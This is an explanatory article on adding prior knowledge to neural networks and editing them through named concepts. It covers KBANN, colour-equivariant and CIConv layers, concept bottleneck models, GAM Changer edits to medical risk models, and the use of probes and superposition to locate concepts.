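A much simpler method worked nearly as well with the same rules. In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega dropped one part of the rules, for which the biological evidence was weak, and allowed two mismatched letters in each remaining pattern. This raised accuracy from 50% to 93.4% without a network. However, Ortega chose two after looking at all 106 labels, and accuracy drops to 73.6% with one mismatch allowed and 84.9% with three. When Ortega chose the number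 using only 10 labelled sequences, average accuracy on new ones was 88.7%, and with 85 it was 92.5%. KBANN also reached 92.5% after training on 80. In this task, the labels seem to have been useful mostly for deciding how strictly to apply the rules.

### Fewer functions to tell apart

Knowledge can replace examples because it rules out possibilities that examples would otherwise have to rule out. Suppose the grower records whether each fruit is red, soft, large, and green at the stem. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 kinds of fruit, and so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide them into ripe and unripe. Labelling one kind of fruit rules out half of the remaining ways, so it takes 16 labels to find the right one. If the grower says that only redness and stem colour matter, there are four kinds of fruit and 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them, so four labels are enough.

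*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) also describes learning as narrowing down a set of possible functions. A network that starts with a smaller set has less to rule out. Counting possible functions does not predict how many fewer photographs a real grower would need, because training already favours some functions over others.

For the same reason, the saving usually shrinks as data grows. Once the grower has labelled all 16 kinds of fruit, the statement that size doesn't matter adds nothing. If the prior is wrong and softness does matter, a network with no connection to softness will get some fruit wrong however many labels it receives, but a network whose connection starts with a weight of zero can still learn to use it.

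### Colour in changing light

Knowledge about light is more widely useful than a rule about one fruit. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2021), the aim was to train an image classifier on daytime photographs and have it work at night. Lengyel and colleagues put a new first layer, CIConv, in front of an ordinary classifier. This layer mixes the red, green and blue values into three sums with fixed weights, one for brightness and two for colour. It then measures how fast each sum changes across the image and divides by the local brightness. For the brightness E and its change Eₓ in the horizontal direction, this gives:

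Wₓ = Eₓ / E

If Eₓ is 0.4 and E is 0.6, the result is 0.67. Halving the light halves both numbers, so the result stays the same. The layer combines the results for all three sums and both directions into one map of the edges in the image. Training sets only one number in the layer, which determines how much to blur the image before looking for edges.

The training set had 1,000 daytime photographs of each of ten kinds of object. CIConv raised accuracy on night photographs from 48.3% to 59.7% and left daylight accuracy about the same. In a network that marks out roads, cars and people in street scenes, the layer raised the average overlap between the marked and true regions from 34.1% to 41.6% on night scenes. Methods that also trained on night images reached up to 49.4%, so the layer made up for some of the missing night data but not all of it.

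The best version of the layer ignores the brightness of the light but not its colour. Another version ignores both, but it misses edges between weakly coloured surfaces and did worse at night.

### One shape in several hues

An edge map may be enough to recognise a car, but it discards most of the colour information that a fruit grower needs. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) built in the weaker assumption that the same shapes can occur in different colours.

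Their method extends an older prior. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image, so they don't have to learn separately what a tomato looks like on the left and on the right. Lengyel and colleagues also apply each filter in several hues. Shifting the hue by 120 degrees turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red, which amounts to swapping the colour channels:

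(R, G, B) → (B, R, G)

This shift turns the hand-set red detector, with weights (1, −1, −1), into a green detector, (−1, 1, −1), and a second shift gives a blue one, (−1, −1, 1). Training learns a single filter, and the other two are copies that change with it. The layer keeps the three outputs separate, so later layers still receive information about which colour was present. This makes the layer colour-equivariant, meaning that if the hue of the image shifts, the response moves from one copy to another. Keeping only the largest of the three outputs would make the network colour-invariant, and it could no longer distinguish a red tomato from a green one.

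Lengyel and colleagues tested the method with few examples, using 1,514 training images of handwritten digits in red, green or blue. The network had to name both the digit and the colour, which makes 30 classes, some much rarer than others. The equivariant network was right 91.4% of the time and an ordinary one 71.6%, with the largest gains on the rare classes. If blue sevens are rare, for example, the network can use the shape it learned from red ones.

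The same experiment shows that a wrong prior hurts performance. A colour-invariant network scored 29.4%, and an ordinary network given greyscale images scored 24.2%. Even a network that identified every digit correctly would score only 33% if it had to guess the colour.

In another experiment, each digit had a typical hue, and the hues of individual images varied around it. The equivariant network always beat the ordinary one. But once the standard deviation of the hue reached 48 degrees, the invariant network beat both, because colour was no longer much help in identifying the digit.

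Results on real photographs are more mixed. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Flowers-102, which has photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and on ImageNet, a much larger and more general collection. For the shifted tests, Lengyel and colleagues changed the hue of the test images. Colour jitter randomly changes the colours of the training images.

| Network | Flowers | Flowers, shifted | ImageNet | ImageNet, shifted |
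|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 13.4 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| CIConv | 68.7 | 59.0 | 65.8 | 64.6 |
| Equivariant | 68.2 | 33.3 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary, with jitter | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Equivariant, with jitter | 74.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 64.5 |

Without jitter, the equivariant network handled shifted hues better than the ordinary one, but jitter alone helped far more. On Flowers, using both worked better still. On ImageNet, the prior lowered accuracy on the original images by about three to four points. Lengyel and colleagues had made the equivariant networks narrower to keep the number of weights equal, so copies that weren't useful used some of the limited capacity. Sharing filters across hues in only the first half of the network removed the loss. Without jitter, this version reached 70.0% accuracy on the original images and 62.3% on the shifted ones.

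CIConv did much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, with 75.3% accuracy against 93.7% for the ordinary network. Image size may have contributed along with the loss of colour, since an image 32 pixels wide leaves little detail for an edge map.

The 2023 method's built-in symmetry is exact only for hue shifts of 120 degrees. A 90-degree shift, for example, turns pure red into (0.33, 0.91, −0.24), and no pixel can have a negative amount of blue. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) avoids this by shifting the hue of the image instead of rotating the filter, which made the mismatch more than a thousand times smaller.

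The 2024 method handles shifts in saturation (how vivid a colour is) and lightness only approximately. Saturation has a maximum, unlike hue, which forms a circle. If the maximum is 1, adding 0.3 to saturations of 0.8 and 0.9 turns both into 1, and the difference between them is lost. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made these shifts exact too by placing each scale on a circle, where every value between the two ends appears twice, so a shift never runs off the end. The mismatch for saturation fell from 0.445 to about 0.000005.

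They also trained networks on computer-generated images of simple objects and tested them on hues missing from the training set. An ordinary network misclassified 51% of the images, while their network and the 2024 one each misclassified at most 0.03%. The colours in these images change in exactly the way those two networks are built to handle, so their designs should help less with real photographs.

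### Starting weights for larger networks

A similar idea helps vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. With ordinary random starting weights, a vision transformer treats neighbouring patches no differently from distant ones, whereas a convolutional network always combines neighbours. Vision transformers therefore do poorly on small datasets, and researchers usually train them on a much larger set of photographs first.

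In *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024) put the preference for neighbours into the starting weights instead. They had noticed that convolutional networks do about as well when each filter copies one randomly chosen neighbouring point as when the filters are learned. An attention layer can imitate such a filter if its query and key weights make each patch attend to the patch in one fixed direction, such as the one just above. On three datasets of small images, this initialization gave the best results then known for vision transformers trained on little data. *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) reports accuracy comparable to convolutional networks on small datasets. Both methods leave the architecture unchanged, so with more data the network can still learn to connect distant patches.

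The weakness is that nothing stops training from changing the starting weights. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) warns that training may not preserve the built-in structure, which exists only in how the query and key weights happen to combine. In an extreme case, the written game-playing network lost most of its success after one training update.

Kim avoided the problem by freezing the written part. A program designed by the language model Gemini 4 Neon counted patterns in 31.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and stored the results in large tables. One table might record how often "tomato" follows "ripe red". Others cover groups of synonyms, associations between concepts, and phrases with gaps. Gradient descent then trained a network of 103 million weights on 10 billion other tokens, and the network learned, among other things, how heavily to rely on each table.

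Kim measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 46.4 with the tables and 52.1 for a model with the same number of trained weights but no tables. Kim estimated that making the network 1.5 times larger would have had about the same effect.

This does not show that written weights reduce the need for data, because the tables themselves summarize data. The program's designer contributed the choice of what to count. The model with tables used 41.8 billion tokens in total, and the plain model used 10 billion. Testing whether the tables save any text would require training the plain model on all 41.8 billion.

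### The "bitter lesson" and fields with little data

In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued against building in knowledge. Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building in what they knew about the problem. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually worked better.

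Protein structure prediction seems to fit this pattern. Rotating a protein doesn't change its structure, and some networks have this fact built in. But Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of one prominent 2024 model found no benefit in building it in and instead used data augmentation, training on altered copies of the examples, such as rotated ones. The ImageNet results for colour equivariance are also consistent with this pattern.

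The reply from fields with little data is that computing power can't replace examples nobody has. Towell and Shavlik point out that training examples are often hard to find or expensive to collect, as with promoters, which take a laboratory experiment to confirm. Lengyel and colleagues make the same point about night-time photographs, since nobody can collect images of every lighting condition in advance. Sutton's argument is about computing power growing over many years, so it doesn't address the problem of a grower who has 50 labelled photographs this season.

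Brehmer and colleagues tested whether a prior can also help when data is plentiful. They trained two networks to predict how solid objects move when they fall and collide. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was built so that rotating, shifting or mirroring the scene changes the prediction in the same way. With limited data, the built-in symmetry helped, but data augmentation closed the gap when the ordinary network was trained on the same examples enough times. With practically unlimited data, the network with built-in symmetry was more accurate at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and its lead did not shrink as the budget grew.

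That result counts against a simple reading of the bitter lesson, but it has two limits. Brehmer and colleagues used a theoretical count of operations, and networks with the same count could differ in actual training time by up to a factor of ten. The symmetry they built in also holds exactly for the task, whereas most of what people know about tomatoes has exceptions.

Augmentation also relies on human knowledge. Adding colour jitter to training photographs encodes the assumption that hue doesn't matter, through the data instead of the weights, and that assumption can be wrong in the same way. When Lengyel and colleagues tried jitter on the coloured digits, the network could no longer learn the task, because the correct label depended partly on colour.

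## Models whose weights are attached to named concepts

Training can change KBANN's hidden units until their names no longer fit. A concept bottleneck model guards against this by training each unit in one layer to match a concept that people have named.

### Correcting one case or changing the model

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first, g, turns an input x into a score for each concept, and the second, f, computes the answer from those scores alone:

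ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a fruit classifier, ĉ might contain scores for "red", "round" and "green at the stem". If f is a weighted sum, each class has one weight per concept, such as the weight between "red" and "tomato".

The grower can step in at either stage. Suppose "red" gets a score of 0.1 for a red tomato in a dim photograph. Changing the score to 1 may correct the answer for that photograph, but the next dim photograph will need the same correction. Changing the weight between "red" and "tomato" affects every later photograph, but it would be the wrong remedy here because the score is wrong, not the weight. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also describes changing the input so that a concept appears or disappears, which here could mean brightening the photograph.

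In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested corrections to single cases on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. For the x-rays, they simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the labels already in the dataset. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

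Without any corrections, the best bottleneck models had an error of 0.418 grades on x-rays, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On birds, the best one misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

Named concepts can also reduce the influence of a confounder. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs, compared with 48.2% for the best bottleneck models. Many species have black wings, so "black wings" appeared in front of many backgrounds during training, and no single background was a good cue for it. Concepts that usually appear with particular backgrounds would not help in this way.

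### Fewer x-rays, but more labels

On the x-ray task, a bottleneck model trained on about 25% of the data performed as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. There was no comparable reduction in the data needed for the bird task. One kind of bottleneck model did slightly better than the ordinary network when trained on few photographs, and the other two kinds did worse however many photographs were used.

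The bottleneck needed fewer patients and only a quarter of the x-rays, but it used more labels than the ordinary network. Each of its x-rays needed 11 labels (ten concepts and a grade), so it used 2.75 labels for every one the ordinary network used. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be a good trade in medicine, since a doctor who is already grading an x-ray can note the bone spurs with little extra work.

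Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote over the labels of individual photographs. An expert could label the species with less work by filling in a table from a field guide. The table would have 200 species × 112 concepts = 22,400 entries, regardless of the number of photographs.

For linear models, Koh and colleagues worked out when concepts should help. Let d be the number of inputs, k the number of concepts, σ²_C the noise in the concept labels and σ²_Y the noise in the answers. If the answer depends only on the concepts and there are many training examples, the bottleneck's avoidable error, as a fraction of the ordinary model's, is at most:

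((k/d) · σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C)

With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts and concept labels a tenth as noisy as the answers, the ratio is 0.11/1.1 = 0.1. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, it rises to about 0.5. A grower would therefore do best with a few concepts that different people label the same way.

### When a score contains more than its name

A concept score can contain information that its name does not suggest. A common way to build a bottleneck model is to train both stages together, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is small, the model may learn to give "red" a score of 0.95 for red tomatoes and 0.75 for red peppers. Both scores mean "red" to a person, but the second stage can use the difference to distinguish the fruits. If someone then corrects a pepper's "red" score to 1, the model may classify it as a tomato.

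Researchers call this leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that it undermines both reading the concepts and correcting them. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the x-ray task, for example, correcting the predicted concepts to their true values made the answers slightly worse.

One remedy is to train the stages separately, so that the second stage learns from the true concept labels, which contain no such hidden differences. On x-rays, this model was the most accurate once all ten concepts had been corrected, but slightly less accurate than the other bottleneck models without corrections. On birds, the loss of accuracy was larger, with 24.0% of photographs misclassified instead of 19.9%. Anyone who plans to edit the weights may find this loss acceptable, since a weight on "red" is only useful to an expert if the score measures redness.

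### Attaching concepts to an existing network

Labelling every training image with every concept takes a lot of work. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided most of it by adding concepts to a network that had already been through training. For each concept they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, which did not have to come from the original training data. They ran the images through the network and found the flat boundary that best separated the two groups of activations. The direction v at right angles to the boundary is the concept direction, and an image with activations h gets the score:

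(h · v) / (v · v)

If the vector v for "red" is (1, −1) and an image has activations (3, 1), the image's score for "red" is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Training then sets only the weights of a new classifier head, which computes the answer from these scores. A penalty keeps most of those weights at or near zero.

The concept can also come from a word alone. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns both text and images into comparable lists of numbers, so its list for the word "red" can serve as v. This works well for everyday concepts but less reliably for specialist ones such as a "blue-whitish veil", a sign of skin cancer, so specialists may still have to collect example images.

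A short concept list can be enough for a narrow task. With eight concepts, the model for distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network, on a measure where 1 is perfect. But 170 concepts were too few for the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Using concepts derived from words raised it to 60.0%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding a second route from the activations straight to the answer, reaching 68.0% on CIFAR-100. But that route has no named concepts, so removing "dog" from the named part may leave information about dogs in the second route.

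### Thirty people remove misleading concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether people could improve such a model by reading it, using nine tasks that each had a confounder. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photographs did not. Thirty volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. Nobody told them what the confounder was, and they saw no accuracy figures until after finishing all nine tasks.

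| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Remove concepts at random | 60.4% |
| Remove the concepts the volunteers chose | 71.9% |
| Remove concepts chosen by their effect on accuracy in the test setting | 74.0% |
| Continue training on photographs from the test setting | 82.4% |

The volunteers took 34 seconds per task on average and removed between three and four concepts. All 30 improved the model on average over the nine tasks, and eight improved it in every task. They achieved about half the gain of further training without any new photographs. The random control shows that the gain came from choosing the right concepts, not from having fewer of them.

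The figures cover only the affected class, so they do not show side effects on other classes. In addition, the volunteers were machine learning practitioners and researchers. Anyone can see that a cat is not part of a keyboard, but finding a misleading concept in a skin cancer model would probably take a dermatologist.

Accuracy also depends on how a concept is removed. In a related experiment, where the confounder was known, setting its weight to zero raised accuracy only from 65.6% to 68.6%, because the class had lost a large weight and its total score was now low compared with other classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore scaled up the remaining positive weights to restore the original sum. For example, if "keyboard" has weights of 0.6 for "cat", 0.8 for "keys" and 0.4 for "desk", removing "cat" and multiplying the others by 1.5 gives 1.2 and 0.6. With rescaling, accuracy reached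 75.0%, but only 71.3% in the version with a second, unnamed route, probably because that route still contained information about the confounder.

After rescaling, the remaining weights are still in the same proportions as when the concept was available. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a way to estimate, without retraining, what the whole model would have been if training had never included the concept.

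### Changing the weight of "yellow beak"

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to write the concept list. They asked it for the most important features of each class, filtered the answers, and trained one unit per concept to follow CLIP's scores for that concept. On ImageNet this gave 4,505 concepts for 1,000 classes, so the classifier head had about 4.5 million weights. Only 34,550 were nonzero, or roughly 35 per class.

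A person can read weights at that scale. "Citrus fruit" has large weights for both "orange" and "lemon", and colour distinguishes them. The names are only roughly right. Crowd workers rated the ten highest-scoring images for each concept, and 76.4% of their ratings agreed that the name fitted. The model classified 72.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

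Oikarinen and colleagues sorted the model's mistakes by cause. Some photographs had a wrong or ambiguous label. In others the concept list lacked what was needed, as with two species of snake whose patterns are hard to describe in words. In a third group a concept score was wrong. One photograph of a strainer had a high score for "a hat", and setting that score to zero corrected the answer. Only when the label and the scores are right and the answer is still wrong does the fault lie in the weights. The edit for that case goes as follows:

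1. Find a photograph with this kind of error.
2. Pick a concept that has a high score in the photograph and matters for the right class but not for the wrong one.
3. Add an amount Δw to the concept's weight for the right class, and subtract the same amount from its weight for the wrong class.
4. Check the effect on other labelled photographs.

The amount depends on how far the wrong class is ahead:

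Δw = (lead of the wrong class + desired margin) / (2 × concept score)

The yellow-billed cuckoo and the black-billed cuckoo are similar American birds. The yellow-billed cuckoo also has rusty patches on its wings, which are hard to see when the wings are folded. The table shows an invented model with two concepts and its scores for a photograph of a yellow-billed cuckoo at rest. A score of 0 is the average for the training photographs.

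| | Score in the photograph | Weight for yellow-billed | Weight for black-billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow beak | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rusty wings | −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total for the class | | 0 | 0.6 |

The black-billed cuckoo scores higher by 0.6, although the beak is yellow. With a desired margin of 0.2, Δw is (0.6 + 0.2)/(2 × 2) = 0.2. The weights for "yellow beak" become 0.5 and −0.1, and the totals become 0.4 and 0.2, so the model now classifies the bird correctly.

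The edit changes the results for other birds too. American robins have yellow beaks, so in a robin photograph with a beak score of 2, the total for the yellow-billed cuckoo rises by 0.4. If the robin was ahead by less than that, the model now classifies the photograph as a cuckoo. The last step of the procedure should therefore include photographs of species the expert did not have in mind.

Oikarinen and colleagues made five such edits to their ImageNet model, changing 10 of its 4.5 million weights. One edit used the concept "a green color" to separate grasshoppers from crickets. Together the edits corrected 38 wrong answers and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The ten classes affected have 500 validation photographs, so the net gain of 21 correct answers raised accuracy on those classes by about four percentage points. All five edits had turned out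 to be beneficial, and the gain was measured on the same validation photographs, so it could be smaller on new ones.

### Curves a doctor can redraw

If the inputs already have names, as in a table of medical measurements, the model does not need a stage that predicts concepts. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

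Log-odds convert to a probability, with 0 meaning 50%. Each curve is usually made of short flat steps, whose heights are the weights. For example, a model of ripeness might have a curve for redness that dips from 1.5 to 0.4 for very dark red tomatoes, perhaps because of one bad crate in the training data. If everything else adds up to −1, such a tomato has log-odds of −0.6, or a 35% chance of being ripe. Raising the dip to 1.5 increases the log-odds to 0.5, or a 62% chance.

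*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a program for making such edits with a mouse. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, or make it rise steadily with as little change as possible. The medical models edited in the paper had curves built from decision trees, but each curve can also come from a small neural network.

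A physician on the team used the program, with data on 26,564 patients, to edit a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model predicted a higher risk at a body temperature of 96°F than at 95°F, which has no physiological explanation, so the physician smoothed out the peak. The predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many of the readings were probably errors, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm.

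In a second model, which predicts deaths from pneumonia, having asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patients with asthma probably got earlier and more intensive care, and this confounding could be dangerous if a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit. After discussion with a physician, a machine learning researcher on the team removed the effect of asthma. They also raised the risk for patients over 100, whom the model had rated about as safe as people 30 years younger. That second edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and caused two false alarms among the 28 patients it affected, who were disproportionately women.

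Ordinary test data cannot show whether the asthma edit was right. The test patients came from the same records, in which people with asthma had already received the extra care, so the unedited model may well look better on this data. Wang and colleagues accept that an edited model has to be tested in actual use, and they planned to follow the sepsis model in a hospital.

They also watched seven data scientists edit a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. All seven gave the program the top rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about the edits. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven found this plausible, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought people should not lose points for having no debt. Another would have asked a finance expert first. One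 participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The program records every edit and can undo it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not stop someone from adding a harmful bias.

### Passing corrections back to an ordinary network

Bottleneck models often lose some accuracy, so another approach is to edit a bottleneck model and then train the original network to reproduce its outputs, a technique called distillation. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) identified the classes that a network often confused and trained a small concept model to imitate the network on those classes. They then set the weights of misleading concepts to zero and distilled the edited model back into the network.

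Suppose the network gives a flower a 50% chance of being bougainvillea, 30% of being a sword lily and 20% of being something else. The edited concept model divides its confidence between the two flowers 25 to 75. The new target keeps the 20% for other classes and divides the remaining 80% in the same ratio, giving 20% for bougainvillea and 60% for sword lily. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to move its predictions towards these targets.

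Accuracy rose in every network and dataset tested, by about one percentage point on average and at most 2.64 points, from 80.92% to 83.56%. But an algorithm chose the concepts, based on how much each one had contributed to wrong answers, so the result is little evidence of what an expert could add.

A control experiment showed that much of the gain did not depend on the choice of concepts. On photographs of flowers, one network improved from 94.28% to 95.36% with the selected concepts and to 94.72% with random ones. The distillation step trained on extra validation images, which may account for some of the improvement.

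A concept's name may also misdescribe what the concept responds to. The method removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower" to separate sword lilies from bougainvillea. A spadix is the fleshy spike of an arum, and neither of these flowers has one, as a botanist reading the list would have noticed. The concept presumably responded to something else in the middle of the flower.

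### Language models with a concept layer

The same design works for text. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) describes a classifier of restaurant and shop reviews that computes its answer from named concepts. One concept was "overpriced", which someone might want to remove because people disagree about what counts as expensive. Deleting the weights from that concept to the answer changed the classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, and a second language model classified most of these reviews as complaining about prices. The deletion therefore mostly affected the intended reviews, but a customer who calls a restaurant overpriced may well mean the review to be negative, so whether the changes are improvements depends on what the model's owner wants to measure.

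*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extended the design to models that write text, with the aim of removing concepts and reducing toxic language. In February 2026, Guide Labs released a larger model of this kind, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), users can strengthen or suppress a named concept while the model runs, and this can replace thousands of safety training examples. This steering leaves the weights unchanged. A learning curve showing how many safety examples an ordinary model needs for the same behaviour would make the claimed saving easier to judge.

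Guide Labs appears to have trained the concept layer of *Steerling-8B* to agree with human labels. A forum post argues that this could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no real effect on its decisions. Suppressing a concept directly tests whether it has an effect. If "red" has a high score while the model describes a tomato, and setting the score to zero leaves the description unchanged, the model must be getting the colour from somewhere else.

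## Finding where a trained network keeps a concept

Unlike concept bottleneck models, most trained networks have no units labeled with concepts such as "red". A grower who wants to change how an ordinary fruit classifier uses redness must first find where the network represents redness. It may be in a single unit, a direction across many units, or a part of the weights.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
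|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | Images in which people have marked the concept's regions | Single units that match the concept |
| Linear classifier | Examples with and without the concept | One direction, suited to detecting the concept |
| Difference of averages | Examples with and without the concept | One direction, suited to changing the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled inputs | Thousands of directions without names |
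| Parameter decomposition | Many unlabelled inputs and the weights | Thousands of rank-one parts of the weights, without names |

### Units that respond to colour

David Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection in *Network Dissection* (2017). A unit in an image classifier produces a grid of activations, one for each area of the image. The procedure marks the areas where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5% over all images, and compares them with the areas people have labelled "red":

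IoU = area in both ÷ area in either

Suppose the unit's strongest activations cover 200 small patches, people labelled 1,000 patches red, and 150 patches are in both sets. The score is 150/1,050, or 0.14, well above the 0.04 threshold that Bau and colleagues used to count a unit as a detector. But the unit's strongest activations cover only 15% of the red patches, so changing the unit may have little effect on how the network processes the rest.

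Colour detectors were most common in early layers, and detectors for objects and their parts in later ones. Someone who wants to edit "red" would therefore start looking near the input, but a change there affects everything that later layers compute from colour.

Red areas in photographs are often tomatoes or stop signs, so a unit that matches "red" may really respond to a shape. Greyscale copies of the same photographs provide a cheap check:

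colour selectivity = 1 − (activation for the grey copy ÷ activation for the original)

If the activation falls from 5 to 1, the selectivity is 0.8 and the unit depends mostly on colour. If it falls only to 4.5, the selectivity is 0.1 and the unit probably responds to shape or brightness.

### Directions from examples

When no single unit matches a concept, an editor can look for a direction in the network's activations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this for their bottleneck models, using the vector perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier, also called a probe. Been Kim and colleagues had named such a vector a concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018).

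A simpler method subtracts one average from another:

v = average of h with the concept − average of h without it

The two methods can give different directions from the same examples. Suppose unit 1's activation is r + g, where r is redness and g is glare, unit 2's activation is g, and glare is equally common in red and other photographs. The classifier can recover redness exactly by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, so its direction is (1, −1). The averages differ only in unit 1, so their difference points along (1, 0).

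Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises redness by 1 and leaves glare unchanged. Adding (1, −1) raises redness by 2 but also lowers glare by 1. The classifier's direction is better for reading the concept here, while the difference of averages is better for changing it.

That advantage disappears if the red photographs also have more glare, because the difference of averages then includes some glare. The two sets of examples should match in everything except the concept. This is easy for colour, since software can change the hue of a tomato without changing the rest of the photograph.

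### Present but unused

A probe can show that a layer contains information about colour, but not that the network uses it. A classifier trained only to recognise shapes may still pass colour through its first few layers because the pixels contain it, and editing the direction that represents colour would then not change its output.

The causal test is to change the activations and watch the output. An editor can add the concept, as in steering, or remove whatever lies along its direction:

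h′ = h + mv  or  h′ = h − ((h · v)/(v · v)) v

If the network uses redness to recognise tomatoes, adding "red" should raise the "tomato" score and removing "red" should lower it. A random direction of the same length should have much less effect. Been Kim and colleagues used a version of this test that needs only the slope of the class score along the concept direction v. They reported the share of a class's images with a positive slope and compared it with the shares for directions trained on random images.

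Finding no effect after removing units is weaker evidence than finding one. If two groups of units both encode redness, removing one group may change nothing, even though the network normally uses both. Causal tracing applies a similar test to facts in language models, but the place it finds may not be the best place to edit.

### The arithmetic of superposition

Even a direction that passes the causal test may overlap with others. Take two random directions of length 1 in a space of n dimensions. The typical size of their overlap (the dot product) is:

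1/√n

For 1,000 dimensions this is about 0.03. Adding one unit of "red" therefore changes the score for another concept by only about 0.03.

When many concepts are active at once, the interference from their overlaps adds up. Some overlaps are positive and some negative, so the total grows with the square root of the number of active concepts. With 50 active concepts, each of strength 1, a score for "red" that should be 0 will typically be off by about √50 × 0.03, or 0.2, which is still easy to distinguish from 1. With 500 active concepts, the interference is about 0.7, and the score is no longer reliable.

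A layer can store many more concepts than it has units if only a few of them are active at once. Research in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal from the AI company Anthropic, showed that this can arise in training when each useful concept appears in only a small share of the data.

Some pairs of concepts overlap much more than the typical 0.03. If a layer stores 10,000 concepts in random directions, about 16 of them overlap with "red" by more than 0.1. An edit that adds 10 units of "red" changes the score for each of those 16 by more than 1, as much as if the concept had appeared or disappeared.

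### Why one weight serves many concepts

Suppose a layer has two units and represents "red" along (0.6, 0.8) and "striped" along (0.8, −0.6). The next layer computes a score for "tomato" as red minus half of striped. Its two weights are:

1 · (0.6, 0.8) − 0.5 · (0.8, −0.6) = (0.2, 1.1)

Neither weight affects only "red". Raising the second weight from 1.1 to 1.6 changes the influence of "red" from 1 to 1.4 and that of "striped" from −0.5 to −0.8. To change the influence of "red" alone, an editor has to change both weights along the direction for "red". Adding 0.5 · (0.6, 0.8) gives weights of (0.5, 1.5), which raises the influence of "red" to 1.5 and leaves that of "striped" at −0.5.

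If the layer also stores "soft" along (1, 0), the same edit raises the influence of "soft" from 0.2 to 0.5. A layer with two units cannot have three directions that do not overlap.

The positions of these weights mean nothing in themselves. If P is a table that shuffles the units of a layer and Pᵀ is the one that puts them back, then:

W₂ ReLU(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) ReLU(PW₁x)

Swapping the two units turns the tomato weights (0.2, 1.1) into (1.1, 0.2) and leaves every answer the same. Mixing units, for example by replacing two of them with their sum and difference, generally changes what the network computes, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. This makes single units special among all possible directions, but it doesn't guarantee that each one stands for a concept.

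### Directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that looks for overlapping directions without being told which concepts to find. It turns a layer's activations h into a longer list z, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = ReLU(Eh + c), ĥ = Dz + b

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of z:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

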